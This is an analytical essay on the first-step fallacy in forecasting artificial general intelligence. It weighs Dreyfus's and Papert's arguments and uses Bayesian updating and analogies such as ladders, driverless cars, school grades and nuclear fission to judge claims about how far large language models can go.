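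Dreyfus also compared AI research to alchemy. Alchemists had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt, and after centuries of failure they still believed they could turn lead into gold. He rewrote Feigenbaum and Feldman's passage as a fifteenth-century alchemist might have written it, with the philosopher's stone in place of human intelligence. The alchemist could truthfully say that nobody had proved the goal impossible, so the lack of such a proof is a poor reason to expect success.

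The first-step fallacy is inferring from early success at part of a task that the same method will eventually complete the whole task. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming it. The paper also quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who illustrated the fallacy with a monkey climbing a tree. In 2012, his brother Hubert used a hill instead, arguing that climbing one doesn't assure anyone of reaching the sky by continuing. He wrote that first-step thinking has the idea of a successful last step built into it.

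Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. Armer told of one who demanded that a machine prove Fermat's last theorem, which no person had proved at the time. Someone who counts only the final achievement as progress can't tell a promising method from a hopeless one until the work is finished.

### What the argument proves

The inference that Dreyfus attacked has this form:

1. A method has achieved part of a goal.
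2. The rest of the goal needs only more of what the method has been improving, and the method can supply it.
3. Therefore, the method will reach the goal.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but an early success supports only the claim about what the method has done so far. The claim that the method will achieve the rest of the goal needs separate evidence. That claim is false if the method stops improving before it reaches the goal, or if what people are measuring isn't what the goal requires.

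Both problems apply to the tree. A man who climbs 30 metres has covered less than a hundred-thousandth of one percent of the distance to the moon, and even the tallest trees are only a little over 100 metres tall. Height is also the wrong thing to measure, because a journey to the moon needs an engine and a supply of air, and climbing higher doesn't bring him closer to having either.

The comparison is persuasive partly because we already know that trees don't reach the moon. In 1926, Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket rose about 12 metres, which is lower than many trees. The rocket was still the better start, which people could know from physics but not from comparing heights. It carried its own oxygen and didn't need air to push against, so a larger one could keep working in space.

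Alchemy is a closer comparison with AI because the alchemists couldn't know the limits of their method. Chemical reactions rearrange atoms but don't turn one element into another, and nobody in the fifteenth century knew about atomic nuclei. Dreyfus notes that people eventually made gold from lead, but only after moving from alchemy to chemistry and then to nuclear physics.

Mitchell gives examples from AI of measuring the wrong thing. By 2021, the best programs had beaten human scores on benchmarks such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, and the press announced that computers were becoming better readers than people. But many of these benchmarks let programs use shortcuts, which are statistical patterns that lead to the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose that whenever a question begins with "When", the passage contains only one date. A program can then answer those questions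 correctly by copying the date, without using the rest of the passage.

Mitchell thinks names encourage this kind of mistake. She cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to use a name like "G0034" instead and see whether they could convince anyone that G0034 understood something.

### How much should one success change a forecast?

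We can also treat an early success as evidence and ask how strong it is. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

P(R | S) = P(S | R) × P(R) / [P(S | R) × P(R) + P(S | not R) × P(not R)]

- R is the claim that the method will reach its goal, and S is the early success.
- P(R) is the chance we gave the claim before the success, and P(not R) is 1 − P(R).
- P(S | R) is the chance of the success if the method will reach its goal.
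- P(S | not R) is the chance of the same success if it won't.
- P(R | S) is the chance we should give the claim afterwards.

Suppose we start with a 20% probability that a method will reach its goal. If early success has an 80% chance of occurring with a method that will reach the goal and a 40% chance with one that won't, seeing it raises the probability to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.32), or 33%. The table shows how this result depends on the chance of early success with a method that won't reach the goal.

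| Chance of the success if the method will reach the goal | Chance if it won't | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 20% | 67% |

Climbing a tree belongs in the top row, because a fit man can do it whether or not trees lead to the moon. But some early successes are evidence that a method will reach its goal. If the chance of early success is 0.8 for a method that will reach its goal and 0.4 for one that won't, a failure would have lowered the forecast from 20% to about 8%, and anyone who would have counted that failure against the method has to count the success in its favour.

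Bar-Hillel's account of machine translation, which Dreyfus quotes, explains why early successes are often weak evidence. Researchers solved many problems in the first year, and many of them felt that a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. For example, a mechanical dictionary can replace most English words with French ones, but it can't tell whether "bank" means a place that keeps money or the side of a river. A method could therefore have produced a good dictionary even if it could never lead to a working translation system.

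A series of successes can be strong evidence, but only if each adds new information. Three independent successes, each twice as likely if the method will reach the goal than if it won't, would raise the probability that it will from 20% to 67%. Benchmark results are rarely independent. One common factor accounts for most of the differences between models on standard benchmarks, so a model that does well on one will probably do well on the next, whether or not its method can lead to AGI.

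### What Dreyfus predicted

Dreyfus did supply the missing premise about a ceiling. He argued that digital computers had one and that AI was already close to it. His evidence was a pattern of early success followed by stagnation:

- **Chess:** A program beat a weak player on a reduced board in the mid-1950s. Nine years later, programs still played badly, though now on a full board. In 1960, a ten-year-old novice had beaten one of the best-known programs in 35 moves.
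- **Translation:** Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on research, but programs still couldn't reliably use context to choose the right word.
- **Pattern recognition:** Programs could recognise hand-printed letters of different sizes, but no machine could read ordinary books and journals in a variety of layouts and typefaces.

Dreyfus thought these failures had a common cause. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended before working out any moves in detail. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the detailed work "counting out". Computers could only count out, and the number of possible sequences of moves soon became unmanageable. People can also keep countless facts in the background until they matter. Someone betting on a horse can take account of its allergy to goldenrod if the subject comes up, but a programmer can't list every such fact in advance.

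Dreyfus therefore divided intelligent activity into four areas and denied that success in one was a reason to expect success in the others.

| Area | Examples | His forecast for digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memory games, word-by-word translation | Suitable for programming | Programs could already do much of this |
| Simple formal tasks | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading typed pages | More progress | Computers do all of these well |
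| Complex formal tasks | Chess, Go, proofs in harder areas of mathematics | Success only to a small extent | Computers beat the best players at chess and Go, and LLMs help to prove new theorems |
| Non-formal tasks | Riddles, translation that depends on context, recognising varied patterns | No success | Neural networks translate, recognise images and hold conversations |

Dreyfus deserves credit for stating a test in advance. Armer had asked for a clearly defined task that only people could do at the time but that machines might do later. Dreyfus offered the non-formal tasks and said that a machine that could do them would not be a digital computer. Neural networks running on digital computers have since done many of them.

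### Was Dreyfus wrong, or right about the programs of his time?

Taken literally, Dreyfus was wrong that significant progress in the two harder areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He wrote that the only existing prototype of such a computer was the human brain. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but said that nobody knew the equations and that solving even the simplest of them would take far too long.

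Neural networks avoided this problem because they don't reproduce the brain's chemistry. They also show what was wrong with Dreyfus's argument about ambiguity. He thought that a machine that works in exact, separate steps needs unambiguous information. An LLM works in exact steps, multiplying and adding numbers, but it can still deal with ambiguous words. It represents "bank" as a long list of numbers, and nearby words such as "loan" or "fishing" change that list.

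A more favourable reading is that Dreyfus was mainly criticising symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Mitchell describes how this approach ran into trouble again in the 1980s with expert systems, which were programs that used rules supplied by human specialists. These programs failed in new situations because the specialists relied on common sense that they hadn't written down. Dreyfus also quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who thought that translation and pattern recognition might need a machine that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", which is a fair description of a neural network.

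Dreyfus and Dreyfus later described two rival schools of AI, one based on logic and the other on statistics. The statistical school thought of its work as an idealized form of neuroscience. LLMs are much closer to that school than to the logical one.

How well the favourable reading fits depends on the task:

- In translation and image recognition, it fits well. Neural networks succeeded where rules had not been enough.
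- In Go, it fits fairly well. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players by using neural networks to pick out promising moves and then searching through the consequences. This resembles zeroing in followed by counting out.
- In chess, it fits badly. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second. Counting out was enough after all.

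Dreyfus was therefore right that language and vision needed more than hand-written rules, but wrong about chess and about digital computers.

His advice to researchers was better than his forecast. He wanted them to study the kinds of information processing that people used and programs lacked, and in the meantime to have people and computers work together. But he also said they could do nothing directly toward building intelligent machines, although Frank Rosenblatt had already demonstrated the perceptron, a simple ancestor of today's neural networks.

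The history of the perceptron shows how hard it is to recognise a real first step. In 1958, the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron to lead to a computer that could walk, talk, see and be conscious. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that perceptrons could solve only a very limited range of problems. Around 2010, networks with many layers began to succeed at tasks that had defeated earlier programs. Mitchell attributes their success to huge collections of data from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods.

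Whether the perceptron was a first step toward this success depends on what we count as the same method. Neural networks as a family went far beyond the limits of the simple perceptron. Predictions about whether LLMs can lead to AGI are ambiguous in the same way.

### Papert's reply

A year before the perceptron book, Papert (1968), an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that AI was not stagnating. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert had arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and the program won easily. When a newsletter reprinted the game beside Dreyfus's remark, Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the present, not making a prediction.

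Papert thought this made the claim of a nearby boundary useless. If Greenblatt's program didn't count as a significant advance, the boundary might lie beyond the ability of most people. If it did count, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had already failed. Saying that machines have a limit means little unless you can say where it is.

Papert also objected that Dreyfus treated a difference of degree as a difference in kind. A chess player has about 30 legal moves on average, and a checkers player about seven. A program that examines every sequence of six moves must consider 729 million in chess but only about 118,000 in checkers. This makes chess much harder, but a faster computer can compensate. A computer powerful enough to look six moves ahead in chess could look about ten moves ahead in checkers. Dreyfus had seemed to say that checkers programs could explore every possibility up to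 twenty moves ahead. Papert pointed out that this was far beyond any computer of the time. Even with five choices per move, there would be about 95 trillion sequences.

Papert distinguished four barriers that can hold up a project:

- A Turing barrier is something that no finite machine can do.
- A theory barrier is a lack of knowledge about how to do it.
- An economic barrier is the cost of the programming or computer memory needed.
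- A people barrier is a shortage of talented people to do the work.

Dreyfus had concluded from the failures of small experiments on early computers that there was a Turing barrier, the only permanent kind on Papert's list. Papert asked whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. This objection is strong because failures are subject to the same rule of evidence as successes. A small program on a computer from 1960 would have played chess badly whether or not digital computers could ever play it well, so its defeat by a ten-year-old was almost no evidence of their limits. The later history of neural networks also fits Papert's list. They needed new training methods, which was a theory barrier, and far more data and computing power, which was largely an economic one.

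Papert judged his own field less well. Five years after he denied that it was stagnating, official reviews in Britain and the United States were extremely negative about its prospects, and funding fell sharply. He expected intelligence to come from a large store of knowledge and well-defined operations on it. He dismissed as romantics people who expected it to emerge from randomly connected machines that organised themselves. An LLM starts with random parameters and acquires its abilities through training, which is closer to what he dismissed. But he was right that an intelligent system would have to be large and that one programmer with limited access to a computer was unlikely to build it.

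### Does the argument apply to large language models?

In 2021, Mitchell used the first-step fallacy to question claims that Deep Blue and IBM's question-answering system Watson were first steps toward something larger, and that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence. Today's general-purpose chatbots come from the line of models that included GPT-3, not from Deep Blue or Watson. The claims about all three systems sounded alike, so calling a system a first step tells us very little about what will follow.

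In a reply to Mitchell, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave a better reason to single out GPT-3. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game *StarCraft*, and tasks with very little. But he thought it was misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step toward general intelligence, because GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples. Deep Blue played chess well but couldn't have learned to sort customer complaints from three examples.

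Mitchell also observed that chess and Go were easier for machines than many things people do without thinking, such as walking down a crowded pavement. Ngo replied that, if so, mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines too. Another reader objected that mathematics and physics are open-ended, unlike finite games such as chess and Go. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath suggests that Ngo was right to take the possibility seriously for mathematics.

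A post on the forum LessWrong, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, accepts that the first-step fallacy is real but argues that LLMs are far less narrow than chess programs. The reviewer guesses that chess-like tasks make up 0.001% of what a general intelligence should be able to do, and puts GPT-3 at 1%. On those figures, GPT-3 was 1,000 times as general as a chess program, and a complete system would be only 100 times as general as GPT-3. The reviewer admits that the chess figure comes from a crude rule of thumb.

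The point about breadth is good, because a system that can do many unrelated tasks is less likely to depend on a trick that works for only one. But the percentages again rely on the continuum assumption, since they treat generality as a single quantity. They don't show whether the other 99% of tasks need more of the same ability or something different. The review also points out that methods from one game can carry over to others. DeepMind, for example, followed AlphaGo with MuZero, which learned several board games and Atari video games. This is evidence that narrow methods can become broader, but only across tasks where a program can practise and get a clear score.

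Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, use the term for the slightly different mistake of thinking that rapid recent progress makes even greater progress inevitable. They also name limits that they expect LLMs to run into, which the argument needs in order to show that a method will fail. They thought that LLMs would "improve somewhat", but one hope they mocked, that models that couldn't yet do mathematics would get better at it, has turned out to be justified.

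Their specific limits have had mixed results:

- **Rare situations:** They expected LLMs to fail at events missing from the training data, because the models lack an underlying logical model of the world. They quote the writer Ted Chiang, who points out that a self-driving car may hit an overturned truck, while a person in a first driving lesson knows to stop. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games is evidence against this as a general limit. But a driver can't learn by crashing, so the games are weak evidence about situations where the first mistake is serious.
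- **Training on AI-generated text:** They warned that models would run out of human writing and train on each other's output, which can cause model collapse. They compare this to photocopying a page of *The Hobbit*, then copying the copy, until nothing is readable. In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid much of the problem by using software to check the output and keeping only what is correct. This is like having someone proofread every photocopy and throw away the bad ones. It doesn't help with a history essay, which no program can check reliably.
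- **One model for everything:** They argued that a general model will usually do worse at a particular task than one built for it. This may be a good reason to buy a specialised model, but it isn't a limit on reaching AGI. A system can match people across a wide range of tasks without beating every specialised program.

Dreyfus's four areas can help us decide which successes matter now. If he had been right, a digital computer would have had almost no chance of translating well from context, so the success of machine translation was strong evidence against his ceiling. That success is much weaker evidence in the present dispute. Most critics accept that LLMs can translate but doubt that they can keep learning after training or handle months of messy work, and a method could translate well without being able to do either.

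Suppose an LLM agent started an office job with no special training for it and, after six months, had improved as much as a good new employee would. Someone might give this result a 50% chance if present methods can lead to AGI and a 5% chance if they can't. If that person had started with a 20% estimate that present methods can lead to AGI, the result should raise the estimate to about 71%. Another high exam score should leave it close to 20%, because both sides of the debate already expect one.

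## What do comparisons with ladders, flight and schooling assume?

People who compare AI with some other kind of progress usually assume an answer to the question in dispute, which is how far present methods can go and how far away AGI is. Some comparisons suggest a long distance, such as ladders to the moon or the slow arrival of driverless cars. Others suggest a short one, such as a child moving up through school, or the Wright brothers flying soon after experts had called it hopeless. Four questions apply equally to both groups:

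1. What quantity is growing?
2. Does the method have a known ceiling?
3. Does anyone know where the goal is?
4. What observation would show that the analogy fits AI?

We can use physics to answer the equivalent questions for a trip to the moon, but for AGI, people disagree at least about where the ceiling and the goal are.

| Question | Reaching the moon | Reaching AGI |
|---|---|---|
| What grows? | Height, or a rocket's speed | Scores, task length, computation or number of skills, depending on who is arguing |
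| Is there a known ceiling? | Yes, for ladders, wings and rockets alike | Disputed |
| Where is the goal? | About 384,000 km away | Disputed, and different for each definition |
| What would show that a method is the right kind? | It still works without ground or air to push against | Nobody has agreed on a test |

### Ladders, mountains and aircraft

A ladder maker can easily calculate a limit on a ladder's height without building one. A straight column collapses under its own weight at a height equal to its strength divided by the product of its density and gravitational acceleration. For ordinary structural steel, that is 250 million / (7,850 × 9.8), or about 3.2 km, and a real ladder would bend and topple well before that. Nobody has a similar calculation for LLMs, so anyone who compares them to a ladder is asserting a limit without showing where it is.

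*The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a short forum post, replaces the tree in Dreyfus's argument with Mount Everest. One reader replied with a joke aimed at François Chollet, the LLM critic who created the ARC puzzles: "scaling up bottle rockets is a great way to go to space". Like Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, a bottle rocket doesn't rise far but works on the right principle for reaching space. The two sides disagree about whether LLMs are more like the mountain or the bottle rocket.

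Another reader pointed out that Everest would be a good place to launch a rocket, because the air is thin, if you could get the rocket up there. A method that can't reach the goal may therefore help one that can. For example, the data centres that companies built for LLMs might help another method reach AGI. A third reply describes the opposite mistake of working directly on the real problem and getting nowhere, when working on related problems first would reveal its parts.

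In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written around 2020, the roboticist Rodney Brooks offers what he calls a more sophisticated version of the ladder story. He compares AI research from 1956 onwards to the development of balloons, kites and gliders. He likens deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to solving the problem of engine weight, which made aeroplanes possible. Brooks expects today's AI to change the world as much as aeroplanes did, and to look as dangerous in hindsight as an aeroplane from 1910. But he compares human-level intelligence to reaching the moon, which no improvement to an aeroplane will make possible. That takes a rocket, which shares some technology with aeroplanes but works on different principles.

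Brooks adds that we don't know how deep our "gravity well" is, meaning how hard the goal is to reach even with the right method. The standard rocket equation shows how much this matters:

m₀ / m₁ = e^(v/u)

- m₀ is the rocket's mass with full tanks, and m₁ is its mass with empty ones.
- v is the speed the rocket has to gain.
- u is the speed of its exhaust, about 4.4 km per second for the best hydrogen engines.

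Reaching a low orbit around the Earth takes a speed of about 7.9 km per second, ignoring air resistance and the fuel spent holding the rocket up. For planets of the same density as Earth, that speed is proportional to the diameter.

| Planet's diameter | Speed needed | Full mass / empty mass | Share of the rocket that is fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's | 7.9 km/s | 6 | 83% |
| Twice Earth's | 15.8 km/s | 36 | 97% |
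| Four times Earth's | 31.6 km/s | About 1,300 | 99.9% |

Brooks suspects that chemical rockets might never be enough on the largest of these planets. If AGI is like this, a moderate error about what it requires could lead us to mistake a hopeless project for a hard one, or the reverse.

This is a good argument for uncertainty, but Brooks is also certain that we won't reach human-level intelligence by improving the basic design of current AI, even over the next 100 years. Wings can't reach the moon because they need air, but he names no comparable limit for deep learning. He also says that the goal will stay out of reach for "a long, long time", although he has just explained why nobody can estimate how hard it is. He admits that he held these beliefs before he looked for an analogy.

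The history of flight doesn't show that a change of method takes long either. Goddard's rocket flew 23 years after the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, while aeroplanes were still improving quickly, and people walked on the moon 43 years after that.

A reader of Brooks's essay objects that the space between the Earth and the moon is empty, whereas AI research produces useful things along the way. The reader suggests comparing AI to organic chemistry instead. People once thought the molecules of living things needed a vital force, but chemists learned to make them, starting with simple ones and gradually moving to more complicated ones. This comparison fits the steady arrival of useful AI products better than a moon landing does. It also assumes that researchers can build a mind piece by piece, and Brooks doubts that they can do so with the pieces they have now.

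### The athlete who has never faced an opponent

Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, from late 2024, imagines a robot that wins Olympic gold in downhill skiing, then in gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to sweep every event, but it has never tried a sport with an opponent, a teammate or physical contact, such as tennis, volleyball or wrestling. It turns out to follow plans that its programmers prepared in advance, and it can't react to anyone else. An earlier post on the same blog, *The AI Progress Paradox*, makes the point with a tennis player. Nobody expects someone who wins all four major tennis tournaments to win the Tour de France next.

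Here, progress is measured by the number of events won, which misleads because the events are too similar. The comparison is better than a ladder because it identifies a missing ability that someone could test, namely reacting to other people. For AI, the post points to tasks that models were not yet "eligible" to attempt, such as managing a room of eight-year-olds, writing a tightly plotted novel or finding out why a team is underperforming. Researchers rarely test models on such tasks, so a list of benchmark wins leaves them out.

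A reader replied that many of these obstacles are about access, not intelligence. A model can't work out why a team is struggling if it has never seen the team's messages, but a company could give it the email archive and chat history. The reader is right that the two causes need to be separated, and agents have made this easier since 2024. If a model with full access still gives the team's manager useless advice, it lacks an ability, whereas good advice would show that it had lacked only access.

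The post predicted that some weaknesses would become visible only once stronger models, such as o3 or a future "Claude 5", did astonishing things and still failed at something ordinary. That has partly happened. Claude contributed crucial steps to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but LLMs still don't keep learning after release. However, GPT-6 Astra coped with moving guards in games it had never seen, which is closer to facing an opponent than anything the models of 2024 could do.

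### Driverless cars and the march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. He told Patel in October 2025 that he had taken a perfect ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014, and had thought the technology was very close. Demonstrations go back to 1986, when Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself.

Karpathy explains the delay as a "march of nines". A car that handles 90% of situations has one nine of reliability; 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. He thinks each further nine takes the same amount of work, although it adds a smaller share of situations than the last. His team got through two or three nines in about five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take seven to ten years.

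Safe driving, unlike AGI, has a measurable goal. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, estimates that human drivers where it operates are involved in 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for its own cars. On a five-mile trip, people therefore avoid such a crash 99.998% of the time and Waymo's cars 99.9997% of the time. Human drivers already have between four and five nines of reliability, which explains why a system that worked on nearly every trip was still years from being good enough.

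By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than the company's human benchmark, which works out at three instead of the predicted 58. This is strong evidence that they are safer than human drivers on the roads they use, though Waymo produced the comparison and says no perfect one exists. It doesn't show that they can drive wherever a person can, since they travel only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

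Waymo's robotaxi business is still small. Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 American cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025. In its *2025 year in review* (2025), Waymo said it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, and that its cars carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive there. The other 640,000 or so weekly rides needed to reach the target would have to come from growth there or from other states. The division of Alphabet that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026).

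Driverless cars therefore show that progress can take much longer than expected, but not that it eventually stops. In 2023, Second Thoughts wrote that the cars were still not ready 16 years after the 2007 race that started the industry, because some problems appear only after engineers have solved earlier ones. The same applies to AI. Nobody seems to have foreseen that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that one would drive into wet concrete. Three years later, driverless cars are common in several cities.

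Patel gave Karpathy three reasons why LLMs might spread faster than self-driving cars. Much of the decade of work on the cars went into basic perception and common sense, which LLMs already partly have. A car also has to react at once, which limits the size of its model. And another copy of an LLM costs far less than another car. Karpathy agreed that software is much easier to deploy than physical products. But he doubted that LLMs already have as much perception and common sense as Patel suggested, and said that mistakes in software can be as serious as crashes, for example if they expose millions of people's Social Security numbers.

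The comparison with self-driving cars fits best where a single mistake has serious consequences and nobody will catch it in time. A model that gets 90% of payroll calculations right is useless without a checker, and each further nine of reliability (99%, then 99.9%) matters. But if a model writes good first drafts of emails 90% of the time, it is already worth using. AGI covers both kinds of work, so the reliability it needs depends on the job, and the delays with self-driving cars can't give a single estimate for all of it.

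### Preschooler, high-schooler, expert

The best-known comparison with schooling comes from *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He judged GPT-2 to be about as able as a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to be about as able as a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump of the same size by 2027, from high-schooler to expert, and called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible".

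The growth in this argument is mainly in effective computation. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computation used for training rises by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms add the equivalent of another half. Together they give 10^(0.5 + 0.5), a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He added further gains from "unhobbling", which means changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can use tools.

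Other people can check his figures for computation, but the school grades are his own labels for a few points along the line, and the forecast depends on them. It assumes that the next 10,000-fold increase will add as much ability as the last one, and that going from high-schooler to expert is the same kind of change as going from preschooler to high-schooler. For a person, these changes differ, because a school-leaver becomes a good accountant or surgeon through years of practice on the job, and learning from practice is what LLMs most clearly lack.

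School grades are also misleading when applied to LLMs because children acquire skills in a fairly fixed order. If a 17-year-old can solve quadratic equations, we can safely assume, without testing her, that she can also count change, find her way home and remember yesterday's lesson. We cannot make the same inference about LLMs, because their abilities are uneven. Someone who called GPT-5 a university student because of its mathematics would have expected it to remember last week's conversation, which it could not do.

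A school grade is a poor summary of a language model's abilities. Karpathy told Patel that the models of October 2025 could pass PhD quizzes but still felt to him like kindergarten or elementary-school pupils. Unlike a child, a model can be at both levels at once, because the levels describe different skills.

The general factor in benchmark scores doesn't justify giving models school grades, because it doesn't show what level a model has reached. Suppose a new model moves from eighth grade to twelfth in algebra, and from first grade to second in organising a school trip. Both scores have risen, but someone who heard only about the algebra would badly overestimate the model's ability to organise the trip.

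Aschenbrenner's forecast has still done well in some subjects. Before 2027, AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is far beyond a smart high-schooler. But the best models fall short of Epoch AI's standard for its own staff.

### Rising water and Moravec's paradox

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) imagined human skills as a slowly flooding landscape. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and social life on the peaks. The physicist Max Tegmark later drew this landscape, and *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces his caption. Height represents how difficult a skill is for computers, and sea level represents what computers can already do.

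Comparing AI progress to rising water assumes that AI will eventually match people at everything, because water that keeps rising covers every peak. If a peak's height is a skill's difficulty for computers, we also can't know it in advance, only once AI has mastered the skill. Comparing progress to climbing a ladder assumes the opposite, that the attempt is bound to fail.

Moravec did have a measure of how fast the water rises, because he thought that AI improves about as fast as the hardware available to researchers. The essayist Gwern calls one of Moravec's forecasts, about 10 trillion operations per second for roughly $1,000 by the 2030s, "remarkably accurate", but a hardware forecast doesn't show how high the peaks are.

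The order of the heights comes from Moravec's paradox. In 1988, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers or do intelligence tests like an adult, but difficult or impossible to make them see and move like a one-year-old. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to us because animals have been evolving these skills for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and we are still bad at it.

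Arvind Narayanan objects in Normal Tech's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the claim. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, or the other way round. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. This selection could create a correlation where none exists. In a set of 1,000 tasks, with 250 of each of the four types, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are uncorrelated. If researchers ignore all but 10 of the tasks that are easy for both and all but 10 of those that are hard for both, the correlation among the remaining tasks is −0.92.

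This shows that the usual evidence is weak, though Moravec could still be right. A fair test would need a sample of tasks chosen without knowing how AI does on them. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) makes the more modest and defensible claim that how hard a task is for people is at best weakly related to how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. Even the modest claim undermines comparisons with school grades, because grades rank tasks by how hard people find them.

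Computer vision is also a counterexample to the paradox as a forecasting rule. People used to cite it as an example of a hard problem for AI. Then, around 2012, programs became much better at recognising objects, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out before Moravec published his book. Narayanan warns that people who feel safe from robots because robotics is "hard" may be making the same mistake. He also doubts that AI will soon reason better than people in open-ended fields such as law, because success at chess and other closed problems is poor evidence for that. AI's mathematical results in 2026 don't contradict him, since software can check a proof but not a legal argument.

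### The Wright brothers and nuclear fission

Optimists often point out that experts have badly misjudged what is possible. In October 1903, the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years to develop, but the Wright brothers flew that December. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards, and Enrico Fermi had a reactor working by the end of 1942. Aschenbrenner writes that the few people who now understand where AI is going may "go down in history like Szilard and Oppenheimer and Teller".

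The comparison with flight relies on a pattern in which experts say something is impossible and it then happens, rather than on gradual growth. We remember the cases that fit this pattern. But physicists were right to reject perpetual motion machines, and most were right to reject the claim in 1989 that two chemists had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. AI experts have been wrong in the other direction, by promising human-level machines within a few decades. Expert doubt is therefore weak evidence either way unless it comes with a reason, such as a law of physics that the invention would break.

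Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, which gave the Wright brothers a better reason for confidence than other people's mistakes did. Human brains similarly show that general intelligence is physically possible. But birds gave no evidence that any particular aeroplane would fly, and many inventors who copied their flapping wings failed.

Fission is more informative if we look at what the physicists measured. A chain reaction depends on a number, k, which is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After n generations, the reaction has grown or shrunk by a factor of kⁿ:

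- If k is 0.99, almost nothing is left after 1,000 generations.
- If k is 1.01, the reaction is about 21,000 times as strong after 1,000 generations.

A pile of uranium and graphite could be within 2% of a working reactor and still look inactive to a visitor. People who expect AI to improve itself rapidly once it can do AI research have something like this in mind. But Fermi's team knew that the threshold was k = 1, measured k in smaller piles first, and predicted how large the reactor would have to be. Nobody could have said where the goal was in 1933, but a few people could by 1942. AI researchers are closer to the situation of 1933. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic measures the pace, and nobody knows what value, if any, would lead to AGI.

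### What would show that an analogy fits AI

Each comparison becomes more useful once we turn it into a prediction about AI that could fail.

| Analogy | What we would see if it fitted | Evidence by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder or aeroplane | Some necessary ability stays out of reach however much developers scale up | Learning after release fits so far; unfamiliar games and mathematics do not |
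| Solo athlete | Models with all the access they need still fail at whole classes of work | Failures on METR's two open-ended tasks fit, but two tasks are very few |
| March of nines | Each tenfold cut in mistakes takes about as long as the last | Too early to tell; on real research tasks, OpenAI's agents are still short of the first nine |
| School grades | A model at expert level in one subject can do whatever schoolchildren can | Contradicted by long-term memory |
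| Rising water | AI masters skills in an order that someone wrote down beforehand | Mixed; Moravec's order has held for physical work but failed for vision |
| Nuclear fission | Researchers measure a quantity as it approaches a known threshold | Nobody has identified the threshold |

Analogies are good at exposing unstated premises. Someone who says "AI is improving quickly, so AGI must be near" may not notice the gap in the argument until they hear a comparison with Everest, and a comparison with Waymo can do the same for someone who says "LLMs still make silly mistakes, so they will never be reliable". But an analogy can't show whether the premise is true of AI. Both sides even use the same history. The Wright brothers are an encouraging example if AGI is like powered flight, but not if it is like reaching the moon, for which their aeroplane was the wrong machine.

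An analogy can't supply a date for artificial general intelligence either. Second Thoughts compares AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific to illustrate that progress can be fast even when the goal is far away. At 50 km an hour, a boat crosses a 10 km lake in 12 minutes and 10,000 km of ocean in a little over eight days. We can't predict the arrival time without knowing the width of the water. The blog based its view that AI faces an ocean on a list of things that models could not do in 2024, and that list is equally strong evidence without the analogy.

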